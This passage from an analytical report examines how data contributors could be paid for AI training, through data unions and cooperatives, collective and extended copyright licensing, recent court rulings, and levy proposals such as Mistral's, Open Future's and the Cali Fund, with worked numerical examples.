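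Competition law can be an obstacle even for a union with good data. American antitrust law exempts employees' unions, but freelancers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues think fear of antitrust liability may be the biggest deterrent to organising. They also mention *Parker immunity*, a doctrine that lets a US state authorise and supervise conduct that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid.

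| What the union needs | Photographers | Patients whose hospital holds their scans |
|---|---|---|
| Power to withhold | New pictures, but few they have already licensed | Only where the law lets them opt out, and not after anonymisation |
| Data that is hard to replace | Specialised subjects only | Rare conditions only |
| Protection from competition law | Doubtful for freelancers | Probably less of a problem, since patients aren't running businesses |
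| No free copy elsewhere | Fails for pictures on the open web, unless courts require a licence | Usually holds, though the hospital may license copies without them |

Patients with a rare disease seem best placed to bargain over their data, because developers can't replace their scans. But they also want the research to succeed. If their union threatened to stop a project until the developer paid more, the developer would know that stopping it would also hurt the members' chance of treatment, so the threat would be less credible.

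Songwriters have an easier start because they already have organizations that license music on their behalf. In May 2026, members of Stim, Sweden's music rights society, voted for a separate category of rights for AI (Stim, 2026).

### Organisations that have tried

MIDATA was still active in June 2026, according to onlineinfo.ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*. One of its early projects, an app for recording pollen allergy symptoms, had 8,100 registered users by July 2018. Using the app required a MIDATA account, so the figure doesn't show how many people wanted to join a cooperative. Since MIDATA has never set out to pay account holders, its survival is also weak evidence of whether selling data can support them.

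Salus, a health data cooperative in Barcelona, began with a feasibility study on breast cancer data in the second half of 2016. It had 46 members in 2017, according to its own slides. It later agreed with a hospital research institute to run Covid-19 studies using donated data. A social economy programme helped pay for its work, according to Vall d'Hebron Research Institute's *Vall d'Hebron and Salus.Coop sign cooperation agreement*. Forty-six members could hardly supply enough data to train a diagnostic tool, and a larger study would need many donors who weren't members.

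Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, tried more directly to earn money from data. Its app recorded the trips and earnings of ride-hail and delivery drivers and showed them which work paid best. Drivers used the app for free, and the cooperative sold combined data to cities (Axios, *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops*, 2021). Drivers were to receive dividends once the cooperative made a profit (Wheeler, *Driver's Seat Cooperative is changing the way rideshare drivers drive*, 2020). The Rockefeller Foundation also supported the cooperative.

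One of the main challenges for the Driver's Seat cooperative was selling enough data to pay its drivers, according to InovaCoop's Brazilian case study *Driver's Seat*. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory (2024) described the cooperative largely in the past tense. The entry listed ten members and reported difficulties finding funding and competing for market share, but didn't record a formal closure. A likely reason for the cooperative's trouble is that only city and state governments had much use for the data, and they could also legally require Uber and Lyft to provide it.

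In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union to build a tool that calculates the *take rate*, the share of each fare that the platform keeps. They collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. The union used the data to campaign for a transparency law rather than selling it, and organisers told the researchers that the data influenced the law's wording and helped it pass. The law, signed in June 2024, requires platforms to disclose how they split fares and to tell drivers the destination and expected pay before they accept a trip, according to *Building on Colorado's Success* from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

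Forty-five drivers could not have withheld their data from Uber, which already had all of it. But they were enough to provide evidence, which may be the easier way for a small pool to benefit its members.

### Staying out and breaking away

The Colorado law covers every driver in the state, including those who never shared their trip data. Economists call this *free-riding*. It did no harm here because the union already had the data it needed, but if every driver had waited for others to contribute, the union would have had no data.

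People who stay out of a price negotiation can do more damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical people, a body representing all of them could charge 499.5 for their data. If one person sells separately, the buyer learns half of what there is to know about everyone, and the other 999 can together charge only about 249. If ten people sell separately, the rest can charge only about 45. The buyer can persuade people to sell separately for little money, because they expect the union to sell anyway.

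A cooperative can discourage free-riding by sharing its results only with members. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) models such a pool, in which people choose whether to join and how much random noise to add to their own data to protect their privacy. It finds that members can still free-ride on one another.

Suppose 100 patients pool a blood measurement to estimate an average, and each measurement has a variance of 1. The expected squared error of the estimate is 0.01. If one patient adds noise with a variance of 4, the error rises only to 0.0104, so that patient gets much more privacy and almost the same result. If everyone does so, the error rises to 0.05. Each patient bears only a hundredth of the harm their own noise does to the group.

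Bassily and colleagues find that when people choose their own privacy settings, the groups they form end up much smaller or with much less accurate results than they should. Setting one noise level for everyone and letting people choose only whether to join fixes most of the problem, and the remaining gap doesn't widen as the number of people grows. A cooperative that leaves every privacy setting to its members, as many campaigners want, may serve them worse than one that sets a common standard and lets people decide whether to join.

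Members may also leave as a group. A division of income is *core-stable* if no subgroup could do better by itself, and *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) applies this test to data sharing. Suppose a cooperative of 100 photographers sells its collection for £90,000. Ten of them photograph rare wildlife and could sell their pictures separately for £50,000, while the other ninety could get £30,000 for theirs. An equal split gives everyone £900, so the ten would leave and make £5,000 each. If the ten were paid between £5,000 and £6,000 each, neither group would gain by leaving. But if every member has one vote, the ninety can outvote the ten and choose the equal split, which leaves them with about £333 each once the ten leave. Stocksy largely avoids this problem by paying photographers for their own sales.

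Sometimes no way of dividing a payment among data contributors is stable. Suppose three picture archives cover much the same subjects, and a developer will pay £12,000 for any two of them but nothing extra for the third. However they split the £12,000, two of the archives will get no more than £8,000 between them, and they could share the full £12,000 by dropping the third. The archive left out can then offer one of the others a better deal, and the cycle repeats. An outside rule, such as a binding contract, could stop it.

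### When a union succeeds

A union that overcame all this would control the price of something that costs nothing to share. This could increase or reduce the use of existing data, depending on how replaceable the members' data is. In the earlier example of 100 projects worth up to £10 million each, nine owners of indispensable data stopped more projects by charging separately than a single body would have, so in that case a union would help both data owners and buyers.

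If the owners' data were interchangeable, they would instead compete until the price was close to zero, and nearly all 100 projects would go ahead. A union charging each project £5 million would collect £250 million and stop about fifty of them. Those fifty would have been worth £125 million in total, which nobody would receive. Since each would have made less than £5 million, many would probably be university projects or start-ups, so the price would also reduce entry.

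Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that organised labour could create an unhealthy "labor cartel". They expect trusted representatives to care about more than money, but members who rely on the income may elect people who don't. They also make the more practical suggestion that a union could put its data in a commons that anyone may use except the market leaders, who would have to negotiate. Small projects would then use the data free and large developers would still pay, provided that the union could tell them apart and stop the small ones from passing the data on.

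Members can also protect their income by keeping other contributors out. Stocksy kept its limit of 1,000 artists until 2018, even though customers said it didn't have enough pictures. The vote on lifting the limit was one of the most contentious in its history, since new members would give the co-op more to sell but would also compete for each sale. Stocksy now has 1,900 members in 85 countries, according to Love's *Co-op Stands Out In Stock Photo Industry*.

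The case for a union is stronger when the data is new, because a union can raise the low rates that a sole buyer pays for new work. Like a trust, it could also refuse, on photographers' behalf, to let their work be used for training.

How much each contributor receives depends on how many people share the money. Stocksy paid its members an average of about $6,000 each in 2017, but it was selling finished pictures that customers chose one by one. A union of the million patients in the lung-disease example could pay them at most a few dollars each. The union might do better to ask for terms that cost little to administer, such as free use of the tool in the hospitals that supplied the scans or a ban on reselling the records to insurers.

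## Collective licensing of copyright works

Songwriters have had organisations to bargain for them since 1851, when French composers founded SACEM to collect money from cafés and theatres that played their songs. A *collecting body* like SACEM sells a *collective licence*, one permission that covers the works of many owners, and divides the income among them. According to Tushnet's *Panel 6* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Gervais told a conference that such bodies exist because the right to control copying is useless if arranging a licence costs more than the licence is worth.

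### How a collecting body works

Each copyright owner gives the licensing body a *mandate* to license certain uses of their works. The body sets a *tariff*, the same price terms for every customer of a given kind. Customers pay, and usually report what they used. The body then deducts its running costs and shares the rest among the owners under a *distribution rule*.

Suppose 10,000 photographers with 10 million pictures between them join a body that charges developers 2% of revenue. If the developers who sign up earn £50 million in total, they pay £1 million. After a 15% deduction, £850,000 is left. If the body pays an equal amount for each picture, the rate is 8.5p, and a photographer with 2,000 pictures gets £170. If it instead paid by use, and her pictures accounted for 0.1% of all uses, she would get £850.

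Paying by use is easy for radio because a station can list the songs it played. A developer can list the works in its training data, but it would need the attribution methods described earlier to work out which of them influenced an answer, and those methods are still unreliable.

A body that represents nearly every songwriter in a country is close to a monopoly, so courts review its prices. American courts have supervised the licences of the music bodies ASCAP and BMI since 1941. Queen Mary University of London's *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024) lists two Swedish disputes over abuse of a dominant position. In one, the broadcasters Kanal 5 and TV4 objected to paying the music body Stim a percentage of their revenue. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such percentages in 2008, unless another method could measure use more precisely without costing much more.

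### Members and non-members

A *voluntary* collective licence covers only the owners who have joined. If a licensing body's members own 70% of the songs in a dataset, a developer with a licence still has to remove the other 30% or risk being sued over them. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a legal analysis, adds that small, independent creators are often the least able to join, although AI threatens them most.

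An *extended* collective licence also covers owners of the same kind of work who never joined the licensing body, unless they opt out. Nordic countries have used extended licences for decades, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets other member states introduce them where asking each owner would be impractical. The body must represent enough owners, treat non-members equally and let them opt out at any time.

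Non-members get paid only if the body can find them. If a third of the £850,000 belonged to photographers it couldn't trace, the body would hold about £283,000 for them. Under EU rules, its members can generally decide on another use for money still unclaimed after three years.

The best-known American attempt at something similar failed. In 2008 Google agreed to settle a lawsuit over its scanning of library books. Under the deal, Google would have paid $60 a book and could have sold access to every scanned book whose owner hadn't opted out. A registry for copyright owners would have received 63% of the revenue, according to *Generative AI* (2025), a lecture by the Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson. The judge rejected the deal, partly because it would have bound owners who had never agreed to it. Google later won the case on fair use, so the authors who had sued got nothing.

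In November 2024, Spain published a draft decree on extended licences for AI training, but withdrew it two months later because authors' organisations objected. Developers would have had ten working days to stop using the work of anyone who opted out. The draft didn't explain how they could do that with a model they had already trained, as the second part of Wolters Kluwer's analysis points out.

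### Why the price depends on the law

Suppose that a catalogue of songs would add £10 million to a developer's profit, and that copying the songs from the web and cleaning the files would cost £0.5 million. The most the developer would pay for a licence that comes with clean files depends on what it could do without one.

| State of the law | What the developer does without a licence | Most it would pay for one |
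|---|---|---|
| Training requires permission | Leaves the songs out | £10m |
| Training is free | Copies the songs from the web | £0.5m |
| Unclear, with a 30% chance of owing £20m in damages | Copies the songs and takes the risk | £6.5m |

When the law is unclear, most of the price is really insurance against a lawsuit.

The EU directive allows commercial text and data mining of works that a developer can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved their rights. A collecting body in the EU therefore has no training licence to sell for a work until its owner reserves those rights. If a country then applied an extended licence, an owner who wanted to refuse altogether would have to opt out of that licence as well.

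In the United States, whether a licence is available can also affect whether copying is fair use, because courts consider whether the copying harms the owner's market. In the 1970s a court allowed government librarians to photocopy journal articles for researchers. In the 1990s another court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had also copied articles, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), a collecting body, was by then selling licences for that purpose.

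Both sides therefore have a legal interest in whether collective licensing looks possible. At a conference covered in RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), Samuelson said that a scheme for all works was impossible and that this would end up favouring fair use. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, lists licences in *AI Licensing* (2025) to show that there are "robust and expanding licensing markets".

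### The rulings in late 2026

According to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), fair use is the main issue in most of the more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies. The case outcomes below come from *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a late-2026 summary by Shanna Hollich of Creative Commons, with details of the first two from Samuelson's lecture.

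| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, covering about 500,000 books |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | It was not fair use to copy 25,000 summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in answers |
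| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | An image generator that doesn't store copies of pictures is not itself an infringing copy |
| Like Company v. Google (EU) | The text and data mining exception covers training, but a model's answers may infringe |
| ANI Media v. OpenAI (India) | Training is fair dealing, a narrower relative of fair use |

The judge in another American case, Kadrey v. Meta, also sided with the developer, but predicted that most training would infringe if authors could prove that AI output was flooding their market. The Bartz judge dismissed that idea. Both judges held that authors are not entitled to control a market in training licences. In the British case, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK.

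These rulings weaken the case for buying a licence just to train on lawfully obtained works, at least in the United States, the EU and India. Developers face greater legal risk when a model reproduces protected work or competes directly with the copyright owner.

### Schemes now on sale

The newest scheme covers AI answers rather than training. According to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a non-profit formerly known as RSL, launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first customer, Yahoo, is paying to use publishers' articles in its AI search engine, Scout.

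Yahoo pays one fee for the whole collection, set as a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Doug Leeds, a co-founder of ILC, declined to reveal the amount. ILC divides the money according to how much of a publisher's material Scout uses and whether it credits the publisher. In an example from the same article, which Deck (2026) quotes, a product that uses an article only to check a fact might pay less for it than one that displays detailed election results and names the source. Leeds had earlier told Digiday that ILC would take a cut of the royalties.

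On the day of the launch, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That looks high, because in the earlier calculation with a price for every item, a developer would spend that much on data only if the exponent linking data to revenue were between 0.15 and 0.35, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.06. No court has required developers to pay anything close to that share.

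Nordic music bodies ask for more than ILC. Koda, STEF, Stim, Teosto and TONO want separate licences for training a model, running an AI service and using its output, according to Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025). They believe that developing or selling any commercial generative AI requires a licence, according to Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI*. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's exception for data mining. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) questions whether Nordic bodies comply with EU rules when they sell licences for uses that the law already allows for free.

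Stim introduced a licence for AI training in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Sweden launches AI music licence to protect songwriters* (2025). Customers pay fees and a share of revenue, and must use technology that traces the songs behind an AI output. The licence covers only works whose creators have explicitly agreed, according to RouteNote's *Collecting society, STIM launches pioneering AI music licence for creators*. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. GEMA, the German music body that sued OpenAI, proposed a much simpler tariff in 2024 of 30% of a generative music service's net income.

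For books and journals, CCC added internal AI use to its annual licences for companies, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC launches collective licensing for AI*. This would let a drug company's staff put journal articles into an in-house AI tool, for instance, but would not let the company train a chatbot for the public. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has announced a licence that covers training generative AI. Payments to publishers are unlikely to be "transformational", judging by what British bodies pay out now, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*.

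These schemes have published few payment figures. According to Wolters Kluwer, responses to a 2025 EU Council questionnaire showed that collecting bodies in the EU rarely licensed works for AI training. The largest known sum for authors is Anthropic's settlement, under which the author and publisher of a trade book by default split the payment for it equally, after legal costs.

### Can licensing cover the training data?

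Samuelson objected to collective licences for AI training in the 2025 lecture and assessed their feasibility in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. She argued in the lecture that developers would need permission from everyone who has ever posted anything online, and that records of who owns what are incomplete. Contracts that predate AI often leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher holds the training rights. Outside music, few collecting bodies could handle the work. Existing bodies probably lack the necessary rights and don't have the data, so developers make deals with publishers, who can supply the files.

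She also doubts that anyone could work out how much each input adds to a general-purpose model, and thinks the cost of running a scheme would probably exceed the payouts. Whether costs would exceed payouts depends on how many people the scheme pays. Suppose a scheme collects $500 million a year, and identifying and paying each owner costs $10. If it pays 3,000 publishers, its costs are $30,000 and each publisher gets about $167,000. If it pays 50 million people who have posted something online, its costs use up all $500 million.

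Supporters of licensing mostly focus on publishers. *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* attributes current difficulties to an uncertain new market, not to an inherent problem with licensing professionally published work on a large scale. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management*, published by CCC, that collecting bodies are uniquely equipped to help owners earn money from their rights. A ProMarket article argues instead that licensing "does not scale" because leading language models train on trillions of tokens from the public web.

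Both sides could be right, since they are talking about different data. A collecting body could plausibly license most commercially published books, songs and news articles. It couldn't license most of the web, so paying forum users and bloggers would require something else, such as a levy that doesn't depend on permission.

Samuelson also objects that collective licensing would need permission from competition authorities. This seems easier to overcome, since ASCAP and BMI have sold blanket music licences under court supervision for more than eighty years. Extending that arrangement to other kinds of work would take political will, and Samuelson thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to pass even a well-designed compulsory scheme.

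Copyright owners also have an economic reason to license their works together. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) models which outputs an AI could have produced without a given protected work. An AI trained without one particular blues song could still produce almost any blues song, but an AI trained without any protected blues recordings might not be able to. So a licence from the whole group can be worth more than the sum of individual licences. This premium shrinks if the training data also contains plenty of similar music that is out of copyright.

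### Who receives the fees

Licence fees go to the copyright owner, who may not be the person who made the work. If the photographer with 2,000 pictures had sold her rights to an agency, the agency would receive the £170, and her contract would determine whether she got any of it.

Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam argued in an October 2026 paper that AI licensing fees may not reach creators (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Campaigners often defend payment for AI training as a human right of creators, and in March 2026 the European Parliament said that widespread copyright violations by AI companies violate creators' "fundamental rights". Izyumenko replies that the relevant UN covenant protects authors' interests in their own work, but that publishers, record labels and film studios often hold the copyright. Stronger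 copyright can therefore earn these companies more money without improving authors' pay.

Her objection applies more to some collecting bodies than to others. Many music bodies pay songwriters their share directly, so a publisher can't keep it. The CLA divides its income between separate organisations for authors and publishers. But ILC's members are mostly publishers. Its spokesperson told WAN-IFRA, for *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), that ILC passes revenue to "the publishers who created the content", though freelance journalists may have written some of it.

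*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) proposes an extended licence that guarantees authors a fixed share of the money. That guarantee would be stronger than the French law on journalists' pay, which sets no percentage. A publisher with more bargaining power than its authors could still respond by cutting their advances.

### Use, supply, entry and income

For the *use of existing data*, a blanket licence works like the single fee for an archive, because the developer has no reason to leave any pictures out. But GEMA's 30% tariff would discourage improvements, just as the 30% royalty did in the hospital example. Royalties can also stack, because a general-purpose model learns from text, music and pictures, and separate bodies license each of them.

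The effect of collective licensing on the supply of new data depends partly on how the money is distributed. If ILC pays for articles that appear in answers, publishers gain by producing news that people ask about, whereas a payment for each work in an archive mostly rewards existing work. A voluntary licence might also reassure people like the Unsplash photographers, who uploaded less after the site released their pictures for training without asking. An extended licence could have the opposite effect on people who learn later that it covered their work.

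A single tariff can help small developers enter the market if the law would otherwise require them to negotiate permission with each owner. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that only a few large companies could afford the best data through such negotiations, and calls for a collective or statutory licence on standard terms. If small developers could otherwise train for free, a compulsory licence would be an extra cost. Samuelson suspects that established companies would welcome this barrier to new competitors, since they have already trained their models and can pay more easily. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* proposes also charging for past training, which would reduce that advantage.

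The form of the tariff also matters. The table shows the share of revenue that a start-up and a large developer would pay under four possible tariffs.

| Tariff | Start-up earning £0.5m | Developer earning £1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £1m | 200% | 0.1% |
| 5% of revenue | 5% | 5% |
| 5% of revenue, but at least £100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2% up to £10m and 6% above that | 2% | About 6% |

Leeds says ILC's rising percentage is meant to let new companies in, and the last tariff shows how that could work. Under a pure percentage, a start-up with no revenue yet would pay nothing. The minimum payments he earlier thought likely would work against that aim if small companies could not afford them.

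Contracts may reduce *money to contributors* more than the deduction does. Suppose agencies own half the pictures in the photographers' scheme and keep 80% of what those pictures earn. Of the £850,000 left after costs, photographers who own their pictures get £425,000 and those whose pictures belong to agencies get £85,000. Photographers receive £510,000 in total, or 51p of every pound the developers paid.

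## Levies, public funds and dividends

A levy lets developers train on public material without asking permission, but the law requires them to pay. Unlike a collective licence, a levy could cover most of the web.

In 1965, Germany allowed home taping and charged the makers of recording equipment, because nobody could stop people from recording music off the radio. Collecting bodies shared the money among copyright owners. The owners exchanged an *exclusive right*, which includes the right to refuse, for a *remuneration right*, which is only a right to payment.

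Developers could in theory agree to a similar scheme by contract. The Dutch project GPT-NL, which trains a language model only on material it has permission to use, has in effect recreated a levy this way, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and large developers, whose revenue would make the scheme worth running, have little reason to sign.

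Several governments now favour some form of compulsory payment. On 3 December 2026, thirteen EU countries led by Germany called for changing copyright law to make AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended in November that the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, but didn't say how (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*).

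### What triggers the payment

The two most developed European proposals come from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, and Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge. In March 2026, Mensch called for a levy on every company that sells AI models in Europe, including his own (Tech.eu, 2026, *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*). Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) set out a more detailed plan in November. Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs but wrote the plan independently.

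A law could charge developers when they train a model, but they could avoid the charge by training abroad. Getty had to drop its British claim about training for a similar reason. Open Future instead proposes charging companies when they sell access to a model in the EU, wherever they are based or trained it. Developers would owe nothing for research or failed projects, and nothing for releasing an open-source model until someone sold access to it.

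Germany has proposed a third trigger. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that, under Germany's position paper of 27 November, developers would pay when AI-generated content competes directly with human work. This trigger fits the loss argument better than the contribution argument, since a tool that finds tumours would owe photographers nothing even if it had learned from their pictures. Someone would also have to decide what counts as direct competition, which Mills reports is still unresolved. For example, an AI summary of a football match might replace a newspaper's report for one reader and lead another to it.

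### Revenue or profit

Whether a levy is charged on revenue or profit can decide whether a developer pays anything, because a developer with no profit owes nothing under a levy on profit. Countries set up the Cali Fund at a UN biodiversity meeting in Colombia in 2024 to collect money from companies that use *digital sequence information*, the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes that scientists put in public databases. Drug companies and others use these sequences for free, although many of the organisms come from poorer countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) says large companies that benefit, including providers of AI services related to the sequences, should pay the fund 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. Companies can choose which rate to pay, according to the Convention's guidance.

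The two rates give the same amount when profit is 10% of revenue. A company with a smaller margin pays less under the profit rate, and one with a larger margin pays less under the revenue rate, so the choice always favours the company.

A levy on revenue can collect far more than a levy on profit. Anthropic is an example, whether or not it would count as a user of genetic sequences. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A levy of 0.1% on its revenue would collect $17 million, while a levy on its operating profit would collect nothing. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which are unrelated to how much it gained from its training data.

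Makowska and Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, also prefer revenue as the base for the Cali Fund, because it is steadier than profit and harder to reduce through tax planning. But a developer owes a revenue levy even when it is losing money. At 1.5%, Anthropic would have owed $255 million for the quarter, which would have increased its operating loss by 45% if it couldn't raise prices.

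Open Future would charge a percentage of EU revenue from access to models. This charge is simple to calculate for a chatbot subscription, but not for a model built into a search engine or an office program, where customers pay no separate price for the model. Open Future does not settle how to measure use when the law has to treat such a product as a sale of access.

It also names no rate. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* reports that Mensch suggested 1% to 1.5%, but ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for 'content tax' on AI companies* reports that his article gave no percentage. Both figures are far below the 30% that the German music body GEMA proposed for music generators.

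### A levy that nobody has to pay

The Cali Fund's bigger weakness is that payment is voluntary. Makowska and Curran estimate that it could raise $3.6 billion a year if all 21,690 eligible companies paid, and $929 million with more realistic participation. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, from one company, TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). The fund was still nearly empty in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

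Companies that pay receive a certificate that frees them from any further expectation to share money under the scheme that year. The certificate is worth little to a company that faces no penalty for not paying. An AI developer facing copyright lawsuits has a stronger reason to want legal protection, which may be why Mensch is willing to pay for it.

### Who receives the money

Mensch would put the money into a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. This follows the incentive argument because it pays for future work. A photographer whose old pictures helped train a model might have to compete for a grant with film producers whose work the developer never used.

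Open Future would give most of the money to creators and copyright owners through collecting bodies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The right to payment couldn't be waived, so a publisher couldn't make an author sign it away. A fixed share would also go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects, which look after much of the public material that developers use.

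Suppose a 1.5% levy on €20 billion of revenue raised €300 million. If 30% went to libraries and similar bodies, the collecting bodies would receive €210 million, or €178.5 million after a 15% deduction for costs. If the law reserved half of that for authors and performers, they would share about €89 million, which is about €45 each if there were two million of them. Open Future hasn't proposed any of these percentages, and different ones would change the payments a lot.

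The Cali Fund's founding decision suggests taking account of a country's biodiversity, its needs and the origin of the genetic material when sharing out the money. Makowska and Curran calculate that giving priority to origin would send nearly half the money to wealthy research economies and only 6% to African states. Keeping the same criteria but changing the formula's mathematical form could shift up to 13 percentage points of the funding. A fund that paid for text in proportion to its share of training data would probably favour English-language publishers in a similar way.

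India's proposed licence for AI training would pay only copyright owners who register. A government committee recommended the compulsory licence in December 2025, and it would cover all works that developers access lawfully (Open Future, *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"*, 2025). A new central body would collect a share of revenue from developers once they commercialised their tools (Informist, *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works*, 2025). Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the plan gives nothing to the wider information commons, such as Wikipedia. If Indian courts continue to treat training as fair dealing, the government would have to change the law to make developers pay.

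### What contributors give up

Under India's plan, copyright owners could not opt out. Open Future's plan would remove their right in EU law to reserve publicly available work from commercial data mining, though they could still put work behind a paywall or login and license it separately. Developers would still need whatever permission the law requires to look up articles when answering users' questions, because the levy covers only training.

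Open Future argues that owners would keep control by deciding who can access their work. That works for a subscription newspaper, but a wedding photographer needs potential customers to see her pictures, and she can't show them to the public without also showing them to developers. European Business Magazine calls Mensch's proposed levy "less a peace treaty than a compulsory purchase order".

Under the proposal in Germany's paper, owners could still refuse to let their work be used for training. Those who allowed it would receive royalties through collecting bodies, and those who opted out could negotiate their own licences. But developers would again have to find and exclude the work of people who had opted out, which would bring back some of the costs that a levy removes.

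How much the loss of control matters also depends on what that control is worth to contributors now. A novelist who objects to AI on principle loses something that no payment replaces, while a forum user who never knew about the right to opt out gives up much less.

### Paying only for proven losses

The economist Joshua Gans would also let developers train without permission, but make them pay only after they cause harm. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that developers and copyright owners can't negotiate because there are too many works. Full copyright protection then prevents useful training, while authors are exposed to losses if there is none. He finds that a rule applied after the fact can do better than either. In the version in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative AI* (Gans, 2024), owners can't block training, but the developer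 owes full compensation if the harm passes a threshold.

Suppose a developer could train a model on 1,000 books, each worth £100 to the developer. The model would cost 990 authors £10 each in lost sales and the other ten £5,000 each.

If the developer needed permission and couldn't negotiate, it would use none of the books. If it could use them all for free, it would gain £100,000 and the authors would lose £59,900. With a compensation threshold of £1,000, it would owe the ten authors £50,000. If it could identify those ten authors' books beforehand, it would leave them out, gain £99,000 from the rest and cause £9,900 of harm. Otherwise, it would train on everything and pay the ten authors in full.

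The rule works only if authors can prove their losses. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of a novelist whose income has fallen and who would need an expert to show that an AI service was responsible. The expert would have to estimate what the novelist would have earned without the model. If that estimate cost £20,000, none of the ten authors would claim £5,000, and a developer that expected this would behave as if it owed nothing. Authors could share the cost of a joint claim, but their losses might have different causes.

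Brinsa also objects that Gans would replace the remedy that got authors paid. American law lets owners of registered works claim damages set by statute without proving a loss, and that threat helped bring about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A levy doesn't need proof of loss either, but it can pay a successful author who lost nothing and give very little to an illustrator who lost most of her commissions.

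The proposals combine the design choices in different ways.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | What the developer pays | Who receives it | Can a contributor refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's levy | Selling a model in Europe | A share of revenue | A fund for culture and new content | No |
| Open Future | Selling model access in the EU | A share of EU revenue from access | Creators, copyright owners, libraries and similar bodies | Only by restricting access |
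| Germany | AI output that competes with human work | Still undecided | Copyright owners | Yes |
| India | Commercial use of the AI tool | A share of revenue | Registered copyright owners | No |
| Gans | Harm above a threshold | The whole proven loss | The owner who suffered it | No |
| Cali Fund | Commercial benefit from genetic sequences | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, voluntarily | Countries, with at least half for indigenous and local communities where appropriate | Not once the sequence is freely public |

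### A dividend for everyone

A government could also divide the money equally among the whole population, including people who never contributed any data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" in 2019. Equal payments fit the argument that data is a common resource, and the government would not have to measure anyone's contribution.

The payments would be small at the rates under discussion. Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year if every quarter matched the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how much each person would receive from a levy on that amount, and from the same levy if the whole industry earned $500 billion, a round figure for illustration.

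| Levy on revenue | Each American, from Anthropic alone | Each American, from $500bn | Each person in the world, from $500bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $15 | $0.61 |
| 1.5% | $3 | $22 | $0.91 |
| 30% | $60 | $441 | $18 |

The American figures are generous because they assume that the United States could tax sales in other countries. Alaska, which invests part of its oil income in a public fund, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Paying every American that much would cost about $340 billion a year, or five times Anthropic's annual revenue in this example.

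The same money could do more if the government pooled it. A 1% levy on Anthropic would raise $680 million, enough for more than 1,100 archives like the $600,000 one in the earlier hospital example. But someone would have to choose the projects, and people who distrust the government may prefer $2 in cash.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes that a public data trust collect material from the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would act for the public, unlike trustees who serve a group of members. Developers that had already copied the web would have little reason to buy a license unless the law required it.

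### The cost to developers and users

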